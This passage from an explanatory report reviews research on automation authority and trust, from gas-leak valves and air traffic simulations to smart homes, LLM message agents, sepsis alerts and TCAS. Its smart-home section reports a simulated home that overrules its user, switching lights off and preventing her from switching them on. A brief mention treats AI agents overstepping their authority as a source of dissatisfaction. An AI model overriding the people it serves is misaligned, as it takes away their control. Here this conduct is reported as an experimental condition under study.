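At these costs, the original setting is better for a warning and the stricter one is better for an automatic valve. The stricter setting prevents nearly 40 needless closures with an automatic valve but only about 4 with a warning, because the operator would have caught most of the false alarms anyway. It also misses 2 more leaks with the valve and 1.8 more with the warning. The original setting is therefore better for a warning if a missed leak costs more than 2.2 times as much as a needless closure, but for an automatic valve a missed leak would have to cost more than 19.8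 times as much.

Automatic action can also have a stricter threshold than a warning because it is faster than an operator's response. A warning has to come early enough for the operator to notice it, decide and act, when the evidence may still be weak. If a valve closes in three seconds, the system can take several more readings before closing it.

But a detector that acts automatically does not always need stronger evidence. If a missed leak is likely to cause an explosion, the harm may be well above the 19.8 mark, and the original setting is better for both. If the operator has no time to check, or nothing to check against, she cannot filter out false alarms, so there is no reason to set the two thresholds differently. The automatic action may also be milder than the operator's. A system that only reduces the gas flow for ten seconds could reasonably act on weaker evidence than an operator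 would need to stop the plant.

These numbers make experiments on authority and trust harder to interpret. When the detector gains control of the valve, needless closures rise from 5 to 50 even though it is no less accurate. If the operator then trusts it less, she may be reacting to her loss of control or to the extra closures.

### Better routine work, worse recovery

The main evidence on performance comes from a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. It found that more automation improves routine work but leaves people less able to cope when the automation fails. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) explain this pattern, known as the lumberjack effect, with the phrase "the higher the trees, the harder they fall" in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*.

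Few of the 18 experiments reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the rankings agreed. Tau is +1 if a measure rises with every step in automation and −1 if it falls with every step. Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of what is happening in the system and its surroundings and what will happen next.

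| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit to routine performance is the best supported of these results. The fall in workload narrowly missed statistical significance, and the findings on situation awareness were mixed. It got worse with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and improved in two. Tau shows only how consistently a measure rises or falls, so a designer cannot use these figures to predict how much slower or less accurate an operator will be.

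The sharpest change came between automation that analyses information and automation that selects an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. The gas detector crosses it when its alert changes from a horn to the instruction "Close valve 4", even though the system has no authority yet to operate the valve. One explanation is that people keep the situation in mind better when they choose the action themselves. However, the researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and only two of the six experiments appear to have measured recovery, judging by their individual figures. One of the two, by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), required participants to keep a changing process within its target range. It showed one of the strongest trade-offs in the set, with a tau of +0.91 for routine performance,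 −0.82 for recovery and −0.71 for situation awareness.

None of these is a measure of trust. At most, the meta-analysis counted some errors that might result from overtrust, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor situation awareness. Poor recovery also does not prove that trust was badly calibrated, because an operator who correctly trusts a system that fails once a year may still be out of practice when it does.

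Griffiths and colleagues compared a system that warned operators with one that acted by itself. They asked 204 students to manage simulated air traffic, which included 30 pairs of aircraft on course to come too close. For half the students, the software highlighted pairs that might conflict, and the student decided whether to move one. For the other half, the software changed an aircraft's altitude without asking. Both versions responded to 24 of the conflicts and missed the same six. Students whose software only highlighted conflicts resolved the missed ones faster than students whose software changed altitudes.

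This result fits the lumberjack effect, but the two versions differed in more than authority. The highlighting also marked 18 near misses, which needed no action, so at most 57 per cent of the highlighted pairs were real conflicts. Students who saw the highlighting had to keep judging whether aircraft would collide, so they practised the skill they needed when the software failed.

In an earlier study with pilots, *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets, and the pilot kept control of the last step, weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation.

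Giving the system more authority does not always reduce situation awareness. In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (2021), users performed a simple task better when the robot navigated by itself, and a complex task better when they helped steer it. Yet in the complex task they seemed more aware of obstacles when the robot navigated by itself, perhaps because they had more attention to spare for the surroundings.

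Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) challenge the lumberjack effect most directly, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They had expert operators perform realistic control tasks in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that weaknesses in the simulation, the measures and the results limit the conclusions the study supports.

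Neither side has much evidence about experts. Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, and only three experiments used experts. A single simulator study that found no trade-off cannot rule one out. But students who have just learned a task may lose track of it more easily than operators with years of practice. The trade-off is reasonably well supported for novices in simplified tasks but unsettled for trained crews.

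NASA presentation slides recommend transparency, which supports situation awareness, to reduce the problems that follow when highly automated systems fail. Gegoff and colleagues' drone experiment only partly supports this idea, because a more transparent display helped people use good advice but did not help them reject bad advice.

### Trust and where operators look

Trust could contribute to poor recovery by drawing attention away from the automation. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments that recorded where people looked. Participants looked at the automated task less often when they trusted the automation's performance more. Trust in how the automation worked or in its purpose did not show this relationship.

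The evidence is correlational, so trust may reduce checking, or people who check less may see fewer faults and therefore trust more. Checking less is also sensible if the automation rarely fails, as the earlier research on complacency suggests. It becomes a problem when the system has so much authority that an operator who checks late cannot prevent the harm. An operator who checks a warning display once a minute may still have time to act, but one who checks an automatic valve once a minute will find that it has already closed.

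Griffiths and colleagues asked the students to rate their trust every three minutes. After ratings above their own average, students resolved more of the conflicts that the software missed, whichever version they had. In an earlier experiment by the same team, however, higher trust led to slower responses. Students' trust may sometimes rise because they have learned what the software can do and at other times because they have stopped checking it, and a rating alone cannot distinguish between the two.

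### When a smart home overrules its owner

*The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (Halvachi, Nazari Shirehjini and colleagues, 2023) measured trust itself at different levels of automation. Volunteers visited a simulated smart home online, did small jobs such as switching on a lamp, and filled in a twelve-item trust questionnaire. The researchers varied what the home did by itself, how often it acted, and how strongly it acted against the user's wishes. In one scenario, the user switches on the lights and the home switches them off to save energy, then prevents her from switching them on again. The simulated home followed fixed scenarios and rules, so it did not learn a user's habits.

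The researchers collected 324 responses and analysed 128 after removing those that were rushed, inconsistent or otherwise suspect. That left an average of eight people for each of the 16 combinations of conditions. Higher scores in the table mean more trust and more willingness to accept the home.

| Level | What the home did | Trust | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only carried out commands | 6.71 | 3.93 |
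| 1 | Gave information or suggestions | 5.12 | 3.75 |
| 2 | Acted after the user agreed | 6.35 | 4.43 |
| 3 | Acted without asking or telling the user, who could not stop it | 5.83 | 3.89 |

Trust was lowest at level 1, where the home could do nothing without the user. If authority lowered trust by itself, the scores should have fallen steadily from level 0 to level 3. The messages at level 1 may have irritated people, since one version showed a warning about energy use every 30 seconds, but the frequency of automation had no significant effect on trust. People accepted the home most readily when it asked for their consent.

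Halvachi and colleagues also found a clear interaction between level and conflict, and concluded that level mattered more when conflict was strong. The F ratios from their separate tests, however, imply that level explained about 38 per cent of the variation in trust when conflict was weak or absent and 39 per cent when it was strong. The main difference was in which levels people trusted. With little conflict, trust in the level 3 home averaged 6.71, which was not significantly different from trust in a home that only obeyed. With strong conflict, people trusted the level 3 home significantly less than the obedient one, but did not trust the home that asked for consent significantly less.

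People seem to have tolerated a home that acted without asking as long as it did what they wanted, which suggests that authority matters most when the user and the system disagree. The experiment cannot establish that authority itself lowers trust, because the level 3 home was harder to stop and also gave less information about its actions. A user who finds the room dark may be annoyed because the home overruled her, because it gave her no warning, or because she thinks it made a mistake.

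*Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students new to delegating tasks to an AI agent, treats errors and overstepping authority as separate possible reasons for dissatisfaction. A system can make a mistake while acting within its authority, or overstep its authority while acting correctly. To isolate the effect of authority, an experiment would need to give two groups the same system, with the same mistakes and notices, and let only one group stop it. Even then, the groups would differ in more than authority, because being able to stop a mistake would change its consequences.

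### The sense of control

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people's sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's own actions, weakened as automation increased. Later work found the same pattern with robots that assist disabled people, even though users were more successful when the robot helped more. An operator can therefore feel less in control of a system while getting better results from it.

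Douglas and colleagues' own experiment did not follow this pattern. Thirty healthy adults directed simulated kitchen robots with eye movements and brain signals recorded from the scalp. At the lowest level of automation, they steered the robot and chose each object and action. At the middle level, they chose a destination and the robot drove there by itself. At the highest level, they chose only a food or drink and the robot did the rest. Participants reported the weakest sense of agency at the lowest level of automation.

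The likely reason is that the equipment often misread participants' brain signals, so each extra command was another chance for the robot to do something they had not intended. Giving every instruction provides little control if the machine often gets them wrong. After a failed attempt to grasp an object, participants at the lowest level of automation also had to repeat their selection and command, while the fully automated robot kept trying by itself. Even at the highest level, participants still chose the goal and gave up control only of the details.

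In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether people need to approve every action to feel in control. They gave 450 people a large language model agent that wrote messages for them in a simulated discussion with colleagues or relatives. The first version asked for approval before sending each message. The second asked only when a separate model detected sensitive information. The third sent every message without asking, and the user could only watch.

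Asking for approval only when there was a risk increased trust (regression coefficient 0.49) and the feeling of control (0.48) compared with asking every time. People using that version were also better at identifying private information in the agent's messages. Someone who has to approve every message may start doing so without reading, whereas an occasional request signals that the message deserves attention. Trust did not differ significantly between full autonomy and asking every time, although this does not prove that their effects were equal.

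The version that asked only about risks changed more than the system's level of authority, because it also told users when to check. How useful that was would depend on how well the model detected sensitive messages. If it missed many, users could feel more in control than they were. The online volunteers also had less at stake than a plant operator, although the experiment used personal information they had said they did not want others to know.

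### Reliability, predictability and stakes

Trust can change a great deal while authority stays the same. In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024), 80 people searched a hidden grid for odd-looking circles alongside a software agent. The agent reported 20, 50 or 100 per cent of the circles it found, and it moved in neat rows, at random or straight from one target to the next. An earlier analysis by two of the researchers found that people had more trust in agents that were more capable and in those whose search strategy was easier to follow. The agent could only report a number, so differences in authority cannot explain these results.

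Giving drivers more information can also raise their trust. *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) compared drivers of an automated vehicle who received different amounts of information about obstacles on the road. Both a small and a larger amount increased trust compared with none, but only the larger amount improved measured situation awareness. A brief message may therefore make a system seem more trustworthy without helping the driver understand what is happening.

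Both experiments are consistent with *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), which found that characteristics of the automation had a medium overall effect on trust (a standardised difference of 0.53). The meta-analysis had too few studies to estimate how much trust depends on the environment in which people use the system.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much stakes can matter, because it varied the agent's access to personal information as well as its autonomy. Trust was higher than with full access when the agent had no personal information (a coefficient of 0.97) or only information the user did not consider sensitive (0.88). Both effects were nearly twice as large as the gain from asking about risks. An agent can't reveal information it can't see, so restricting what a system can damage may do more for trust than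 adding another approval step. However, restricting access also changes what the agent writes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of stakes.

Research on AI teammates has focused less on these distinctions than on performance. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 experiments, found that performance and trust were the most common topics and that autonomy was not among the top five. One recent exception is *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), which followed 23 experienced quiz players through 24 matches. Each team worked with AI systems that could answer questions by themselves or advise the human players.

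If an AI answered by itself too early and got it wrong, the team lost five points and its chance to answer. In the other part of the game, players could reject the AI's bad advice. Teams could withdraw an AI's authority to answer by muting it, but they still saw its advice, so they could use a system for advice even if they didn't consider it reliable enough to act alone. An engineer might similarly keep a gas detector's horn but disconnect the detector from the valve.

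An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team muted it. Teams also muted AIs more often on subjects where the AIs tended to do badly. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs active throughout, according to the study's estimates. Because the players chose when to mute, the experiment did not test how trust would change if someone else gave the AI more or less authority. The results suggest that people with practice and quick feedback can adjust a system's authority to its reliability.

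But the teams timed their muting poorly: 73 per cent of muting decisions came too late, when the AI might already have lost the team points, and 18 per cent came too early. The paper also reports that teams muted 3.4 questions too early on average, which is hard to reconcile with those shares, so the exact timing is uncertain. A quiz team can recover from a few wrong answers before it withdraws an AI's authority, but an operator may not get that chance if the system's first mistake shuts down a plant or lets gas ignite.

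## Sepsis alerts in hospitals: a system that informs

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's harmful response to an infection. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* (Draeger, Fleischmann-Struzek and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate linking sepsis to a fifth of all deaths worldwide. Doctors treat it mainly with antibiotics and intravenous fluids, and patients who receive these early are more likely to survive. But the first signs are vague, no single test confirms the diagnosis, and a nurse on a busy ward may see each patient only briefly. Software can check every patient's record day and night, so many hospitals have adopted automated alerts in the hope of starting treatment a few hours sooner.

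A sepsis alert has the lowest level of authority, because the software cannot order anything and clinicians can ignore it. Staff and laboratories enter vital signs, test results and drug orders in the patient's electronic record, and the software uses them to calculate a risk score every few minutes. When the score crosses a threshold the hospital has chosen, a warning appears on a screen. It is then up to a nurse or doctor to read the chart, examine the patient and decide whether to order tests or treatment.

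Many earlier alerts followed fixed rules. At one community hospital in the north-eastern United States, a pop-up appeared whenever a patient met two general criteria for inflammation and one for organ dysfunction. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that at other hospitals, fewer than 20 per cent of the patients flagged by similar rules had sepsis. The three systems described below, the Epic Sepsis Model, TREWS and Sepsis Watch, learned their criteria from patient data instead.

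### How accurate the Epic Sepsis Model is

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, released its sepsis model in 2018. The first version was a logistic regression, which gives each item in the record a weight and adds the results into a score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it despite little published evidence of its accuracy.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7 per cent of which involved sepsis. The model's sensitivity was 33 per cent and its positive predictive value was 12 per cent. (In medicine, sensitivity means the share of real cases that a test catches, not the d′ of signal detection theory.) In 1,000 such stays, about 70 patients would develop sepsis. The model would flag about 193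 patients, 23 with sepsis and 170 without, and would miss the other 47 cases. This alert rate agrees with a report by MedCity News (2021) that the model raised alerts on nearly a fifth of all patients.

Epic objected to the threshold, saying in a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that a higher one would be appropriate for doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would then miss even more cases than the two-thirds it already missed. Epic and the researchers also defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but considered its definition, which relied on billing codes, too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

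More seriously, the model seems to have depended partly on what doctors already suspected. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 stays at Michigan and recalculated the model's accuracy using progressively earlier scores. They took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture (a test for microbes in the blood) or a lactate measurement (a sign that organs may be short of oxygen) as evidence that clinicians had begun to suspect sepsis.

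| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any such order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. It is not the share of patients classified correctly, as news reports and commentaries sometimes say. Sepsis occurred in 4.9 per cent of the stays, so with a positive predictive value of 5 per cent, a patient flagged before any such order was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient in the hospital.

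The orders are an imperfect sign of suspicion, since a doctor may measure lactate as a precaution. Records also contain less data early in a stay, which could account for some of the drop. But an order preceded the formal criteria in 85 per cent of sepsis cases, so an alert based on those criteria would often come too late to give the doctor new information. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reported a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Houston. The model's sensitivity there was 14.7 per cent and its positive predictive value was 7.6 per cent.

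Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers used scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. In the cases it caught, the median warning came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before those signs. The second version therefore seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions than the first did.

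The new version still produces many false alarms, largely because most patients do not have sepsis. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60 per cent of cases. At that threshold, its positive predictive value ranged from 13 per cent at Michigan to 26 per cent at Oregon Health & Science University, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old version. Those figures imply alerts for about one patient in twenty at MetroHealth in Cleveland and nearly one in five at Michigan. The Michigan rate is about the same as in 2021, although the model caught a larger share of cases.

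These results may overstate the model's performance somewhat. Staff could see its alerts, and an alert might prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. Their definition also left out untreated patients. But the researchers found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the change of model, which makes a large distortion less likely. The validation did not test whether fewer patients died. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still had the first.

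### Alert fatigue and the silencing of alerts

Clinicians who receive too many alerts may start ignoring them, a problem known as alert fatigue. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes how the University of Michigan paused the Epic model's alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The university had its first patient with COVID-19 three to four weeks earlier. The model may have become less accurate because the patients differed from those it was trained on. But many more patients were also seriously ill, and even correct alerts are a burden when there aren't enough staff to act on them.

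Mirugwe (2026) reports in *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the model's alerts in 2023. He attributes this to fatigue and workload as much as to the model's faults. The figure is second-hand, from an opinion article, and does not show how many of the unacknowledged alerts were true. A nurse could also read an alert and check the patient without acknowledging it. The acknowledgement rate is close to the 12 per cent of alerts that were true at Michigan, as one would expect if staff were matching their responses to the alerts' reliability, but a single figure from another health system can't establish that.

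Henry and colleagues report that in most published systems, clinicians respond to between 6 and 45 per cent of alerts unless the hospital employs dedicated staff to deal with them. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department where clinicians disengaged from an early rule-based alert because it gave too many false alarms. To limit alert fatigue, the team that replaced it chose a threshold that caught 76 per cent of cases, below their original target of 80 per cent.

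Hospitals can also silence further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this. They found that an eight-hour silence would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though it would not make the remaining ones more accurate. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, which covers 31,951 hospital stays near Boston, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found a serious drawback. They ran an untuned copy of Epic's second version without showing its scores to staff. Early false alarms were common in patients who later developed sepsis, so an eight-hour silence could begin with a false alarm and suppress a true one. With silencing, the average AUROC for predictions over the next eight hours fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to chance.

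In the same preprint, researchers found 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted each hospital stay once, but 24 when they assessed the score hour by hour, as a nurse on the ward would see it. If a hospital bought the system based on the first figure, its staff could find the alerts much more tiresome than expected.

### TREWS and its confirmation step

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) and trained it on five years of data from three hospitals. It estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from their history and from how their measurements change over time. At clinicians' request, it raises an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction appears, so that there is something to see at the bedside. The clinician then opens a page in the patient's record and enters an evaluation confirming or rejecting sepsis. The system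 also helps staff coordinate treatment.

Henry and colleagues summarise two years of TREWS use at five hospitals. The system raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters, or about one for every 15. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89 per cent of the alerts, including 53 per cent within an hour and 73 per cent within three hours. The system caught 82 per cent of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38 per cent of the alerts they evaluated.

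Some of the people who developed TREWS also helped write the paper. Its figures are not directly comparable with Epic's. The 38 per cent is a share of evaluated alerts, and it depends on the judgement of clinicians who had just seen the alert. Entering an evaluation also takes more effort than acknowledging a message, which makes the high response rate more impressive. But the response rate does not measure agreement, since clinicians did not confirm sepsis in most of the alerts they evaluated.

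It is hard to tell which feature of TREWS led clinicians to respond to its alerts. The alerts were rarer and more often correct than those of Epic's first version, and they came when clinicians could check them. Clinicians had also helped adapt the system to their hospital.

### Whether a prompt response saves lives

The best-known evidence of benefit comes from Roy Adams and colleagues' 2022 study of TREWS at several hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert did not get a prompt response. Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, attribute the lower mortality to acting on the alerts, but the 2022 study can support only an association.

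Clinicians decided how soon to answer each alert, so patients were not assigned at random to a fast or slow response. The reasons for those decisions may also have affected survival. Sepsis is easy to confirm and treat in a patient with a high fever and an obvious wound infection. A patient with vague symptoms and several other illnesses may wait longer for confirmation and also be more likely to die. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients with clear signs die and 20 per cent of those with unclear signs die, however quickly clinicians respond.

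| | Prompt response | Deaths | Late response | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients with clear signs | 800 | 80 | 200 | 20 |
| 1,000 patients with unclear signs | 400 | 80 | 600 | 120 |
| All | 1,200 | 160 (13.3%) | 800 | 140 (17.5%) |

In this invented example, mortality is 4.2 percentage points lower after a prompt response, even though responding promptly saves nobody. Researchers can adjust for differences that appear in the record, such as age and blood pressure, but not for how a patient looked to the doctor or how crowded the ward was that night. The comparison could instead understate the benefit if clinicians responded fastest to the patients who seemed closest to death. TREWS had also raised an alert for every patient in the comparison, so the comparison cannot show how they would have fared in a hospital without the system.

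*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) reviews 11 studies of machine-learned sepsis alerts in emergency departments and rates the analysis in the TREWS study at high risk of bias. It also describes a randomised trial in a single emergency department, where 68 per cent of patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learned alert, compared with 60 per cent under standard care. The trial is better evidence that an alert can change what clinicians do. Faster antibiotics do not necessarily improve survival, however, and the review found the evidence on patient outcomes inconsistent.

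### What earned clinicians' trust

Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at the first community hospital to use TREWS, after it had been running for at least six months. All of them preferred TREWS to the old pop-up, which one doctor called "irritating" because it kept prompting for another lactate test after the doctor had already ruled out sepsis.

Few of the clinicians could say how TREWS worked. Some believed that it checked measurements against fixed limits, as the old system had, and most thought it performed better because it used more measurements. They did not think seeing the reasoning behind an individual alert would change their decisions, and they had little time to look at it. They trusted TREWS because they had watched it with different kinds of patients, a colleague or department head had recommended it, or they knew of studies validating it. They also valued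 being able to question the developers and adjust the alert's sensitivity.

These clinicians knew little about the system's process but plenty about its purpose and past performance, the other two of Lee and See's three sources of trust. Users can apparently trust a learned system without understanding how it works, at least if they can check its output against the patient in front of them. Interviews can't show whether the clinicians' trust was well calibrated. The hospital was also an unusually favourable setting, because the developers were close at hand.

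At Duke University Hospital, the same system earned different amounts of trust from two groups of staff. Sepsis Watch is a deep-learning model that estimates each emergency patient's chance of developing sepsis within four hours. It displays the patients as coloured cards to a nurse on the hospital's rapid response team, who works away from the emergency department. If a card shows a high risk, the nurse reads the chart and telephones the doctor in charge of the patient. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the doctors. (Four of the 15 had helped to develop the programme, so the sample may lean in its favour.)

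The nurses spoke well of the system's accuracy. They used it throughout their shifts, and the project team sent them figures on its success. The doctors trusted it less. They mentioned patients it had missed and others it had flagged who turned out to have lung disease. One complained that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call an hour later, when the doctor had already considered an infection. Kamran and colleagues measured the same problem in the Epic model. Several doctors asked to hear about cases that they had missed and the system had caught, which is the kind of feedback the nurses were already getting.

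Because the alerts reached doctors through a nurse's telephone call, nurses could check the chart first and drop some false alarms. They learned to open the call with a detail from the chart to show they had read it. But some waited for more test results before they felt confident enough to call, which used up part of the warning time. The doctors still found the calls disruptive, particularly when they brought no new information. Filtering alerts this way moves some of the work from doctors to nurses.

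### Who is responsible for the decision

The clinicians who used TREWS regarded diagnosis and treatment as their own responsibility. They described the system as a second pair of eyes and said an alert might bring another diagnosis to mind, but they followed their own judgement when they disagreed with it. Draeger and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of health workers' views on sepsis care and found the same attitude towards alerts based on machine learning elsewhere.

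Doctors are less free to reject an alert if they expect to have to defend every rejection, even when the system can only advise. When Sepsis Watch began, some doctors asked the nurses whether the calls had to do with lawsuits. They worried that a flagged patient they chose not to treat could later develop sepsis and sue them for malpractice. Several TREWS users feared that regulators might use such systems to standardise care, forcing doctors to treat patients they did not believe were septic.

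Formally making staff responsible for checking alerts also does not guarantee that they check them. A hospital in western Romania uses a machine-learning alert for patients who are deteriorating for any reason, and its rules require nurses to record that a person verified the output before acting on it. Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System*, audited ten alerts for each of 87 nurses. Only half of the nurses met all five of the hospital's requirements every time. A nurse could fail this strict standard by leaving out the software's version number, so the result is better evidence of incomplete paperwork than of nurses accepting alerts without checking them.

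### When nurses follow a wrong prediction

Whether TREWS users are as independent as they say is hard to test in a real ward, because nobody knows at the time which alerts are wrong. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested this kind of independence in a simulation, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses monitored patients remotely. Each participant assessed ten cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high ratings for patients heading for an emergency and low ratings for the others.

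For every case, the participants saw the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and background. Some cases included no other help, while others added the AI's estimate of the chance, as a percentage, that the patient would soon need emergency care, its annotations marking relevant data, or both. The researchers included cases in which the prediction was badly wrong.

Accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60 per cent, while the most misleading ones reduced it by more than 100 per cent. These figures are changes in a performance score, so they do not show how many patients such a system would help or harm. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". The annotations were supposed to help participants judge the prediction, but they had very little influence, even when the data they marked did not support it.

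This is automation bias, even though the system had no authority. Participants had the evidence on the same screen and were free to disagree. As in Gegoff and colleagues' drone experiment, a fuller explanation did not help people reject bad advice. A single number is quicker to read than a chart, and someone who accepts the number may see no reason to study the chart.

Experienced clinicians on a ward might do better. Nearly all the participants were students, and none could examine the patient or had had months to learn when the system was wrong. The clinicians who used TREWS had all these advantages, and they did not confirm sepsis in 62 per cent of the alerts they evaluated. That figure does not show how often they confirmed an alert that was wrong, and their belief that alerts did not sway them is weak evidence, because people are often unaware of such influence. Some clinicians worried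 about this influence themselves. One said that colleagues would quickly start following a tool's instructions and stop assessing patients, and that this had already happened.

### What advisory authority protects against

Limiting the system to informing clinicians mainly protects patients from needless treatment. If the first Epic model had been able to start antibiotics by itself at Michigan's 2021 threshold, it would have treated about 170 patients without sepsis and 23 with it in every 1,000 stays. Because it could only inform, a clinician could examine the 170 and decide not to give them antibiotics.

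That protection uses up staff time. If each alert took five minutes to check, the 193 alerts would take about 16 hours, or 42 minutes for each true case. Clinicians who cannot spare the time will skip some alerts, and the patients then lose the benefit as well. If staff answered 13 per cent of alerts, and answered true ones no more often than false ones, only 3 of the 23 patients would gain anything from the system. (This combines figures from two health systems, so it is only an illustration.)

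The right to reject an alert also does not help staff with the 47 patients for whom the model raised none. A nurse who takes the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is safe may check on the patient less often than she did before the hospital had the system. The response rates that hospitals publish cover only the alerts that sounded, so they do not measure this kind of reliance.

A clinician's veto is most useful when there is independent evidence to check, and in sepsis that evidence takes time to appear. TREWS waits for signs of organ dysfunction, which probably made its alerts more credible but shortened the early warning that sepsis prediction is meant to provide. An earlier alert could do more good, but acting on it would mean treating a patient who does not yet look ill. Clinicians interviewed by Henry and colleagues said they might be persuaded to do that by evidence from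 a clinical trial, or by seeing patients develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.

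## Aircraft collision warnings: a system that instructs

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) instructs a pilot how to avoid another aircraft, for example by climbing or descending. It gives instructions because the pilot may have well under a minute before the other aircraft reaches her, and in cloud she may not see it at all. A doctor who doubts a sepsis alert, by contrast, can examine the patient before deciding. Because TCAS instructs the pilot but leaves the flying to her, it is on the second step of authority.

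TCAS follows rules written by engineers. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, requires it on aircraft that have more than 19 seats or weigh more than 5,700 kg. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes it as the last layer of protection, after air route design and air traffic control. Between 1970 and 2025, worldwide jet traffic grew eightfold, while the risk of a mid-air collision fell by a factor of nearly 100, to about one in 650 million flight hours. TCAS contributed to this drop, as did better radar, training and procedures.

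### From traffic advisory to resolution advisory

TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft. Each reply contains the other aircraft's altitude, and the delay before it arrives gives the distance. Assuming that both aircraft keep their present speed and direction, the software works out how soon they will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If both figures are small enough, it issues a traffic advisory, which warns the crew and helps them look for the other aircraft. If the threat grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction about vertical speed.

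To choose the instruction, the software first projects a standard climb and a standard descent, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft. It then projects several instructions in that direction and picks the mildest one that leaves enough distance. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the minimum is 400 feet. Stopping the climb would leave less than that, but descending at 1,500 feet per minute would leave enough, so TCAS issues that instruction rather than one to descend at 2,500.

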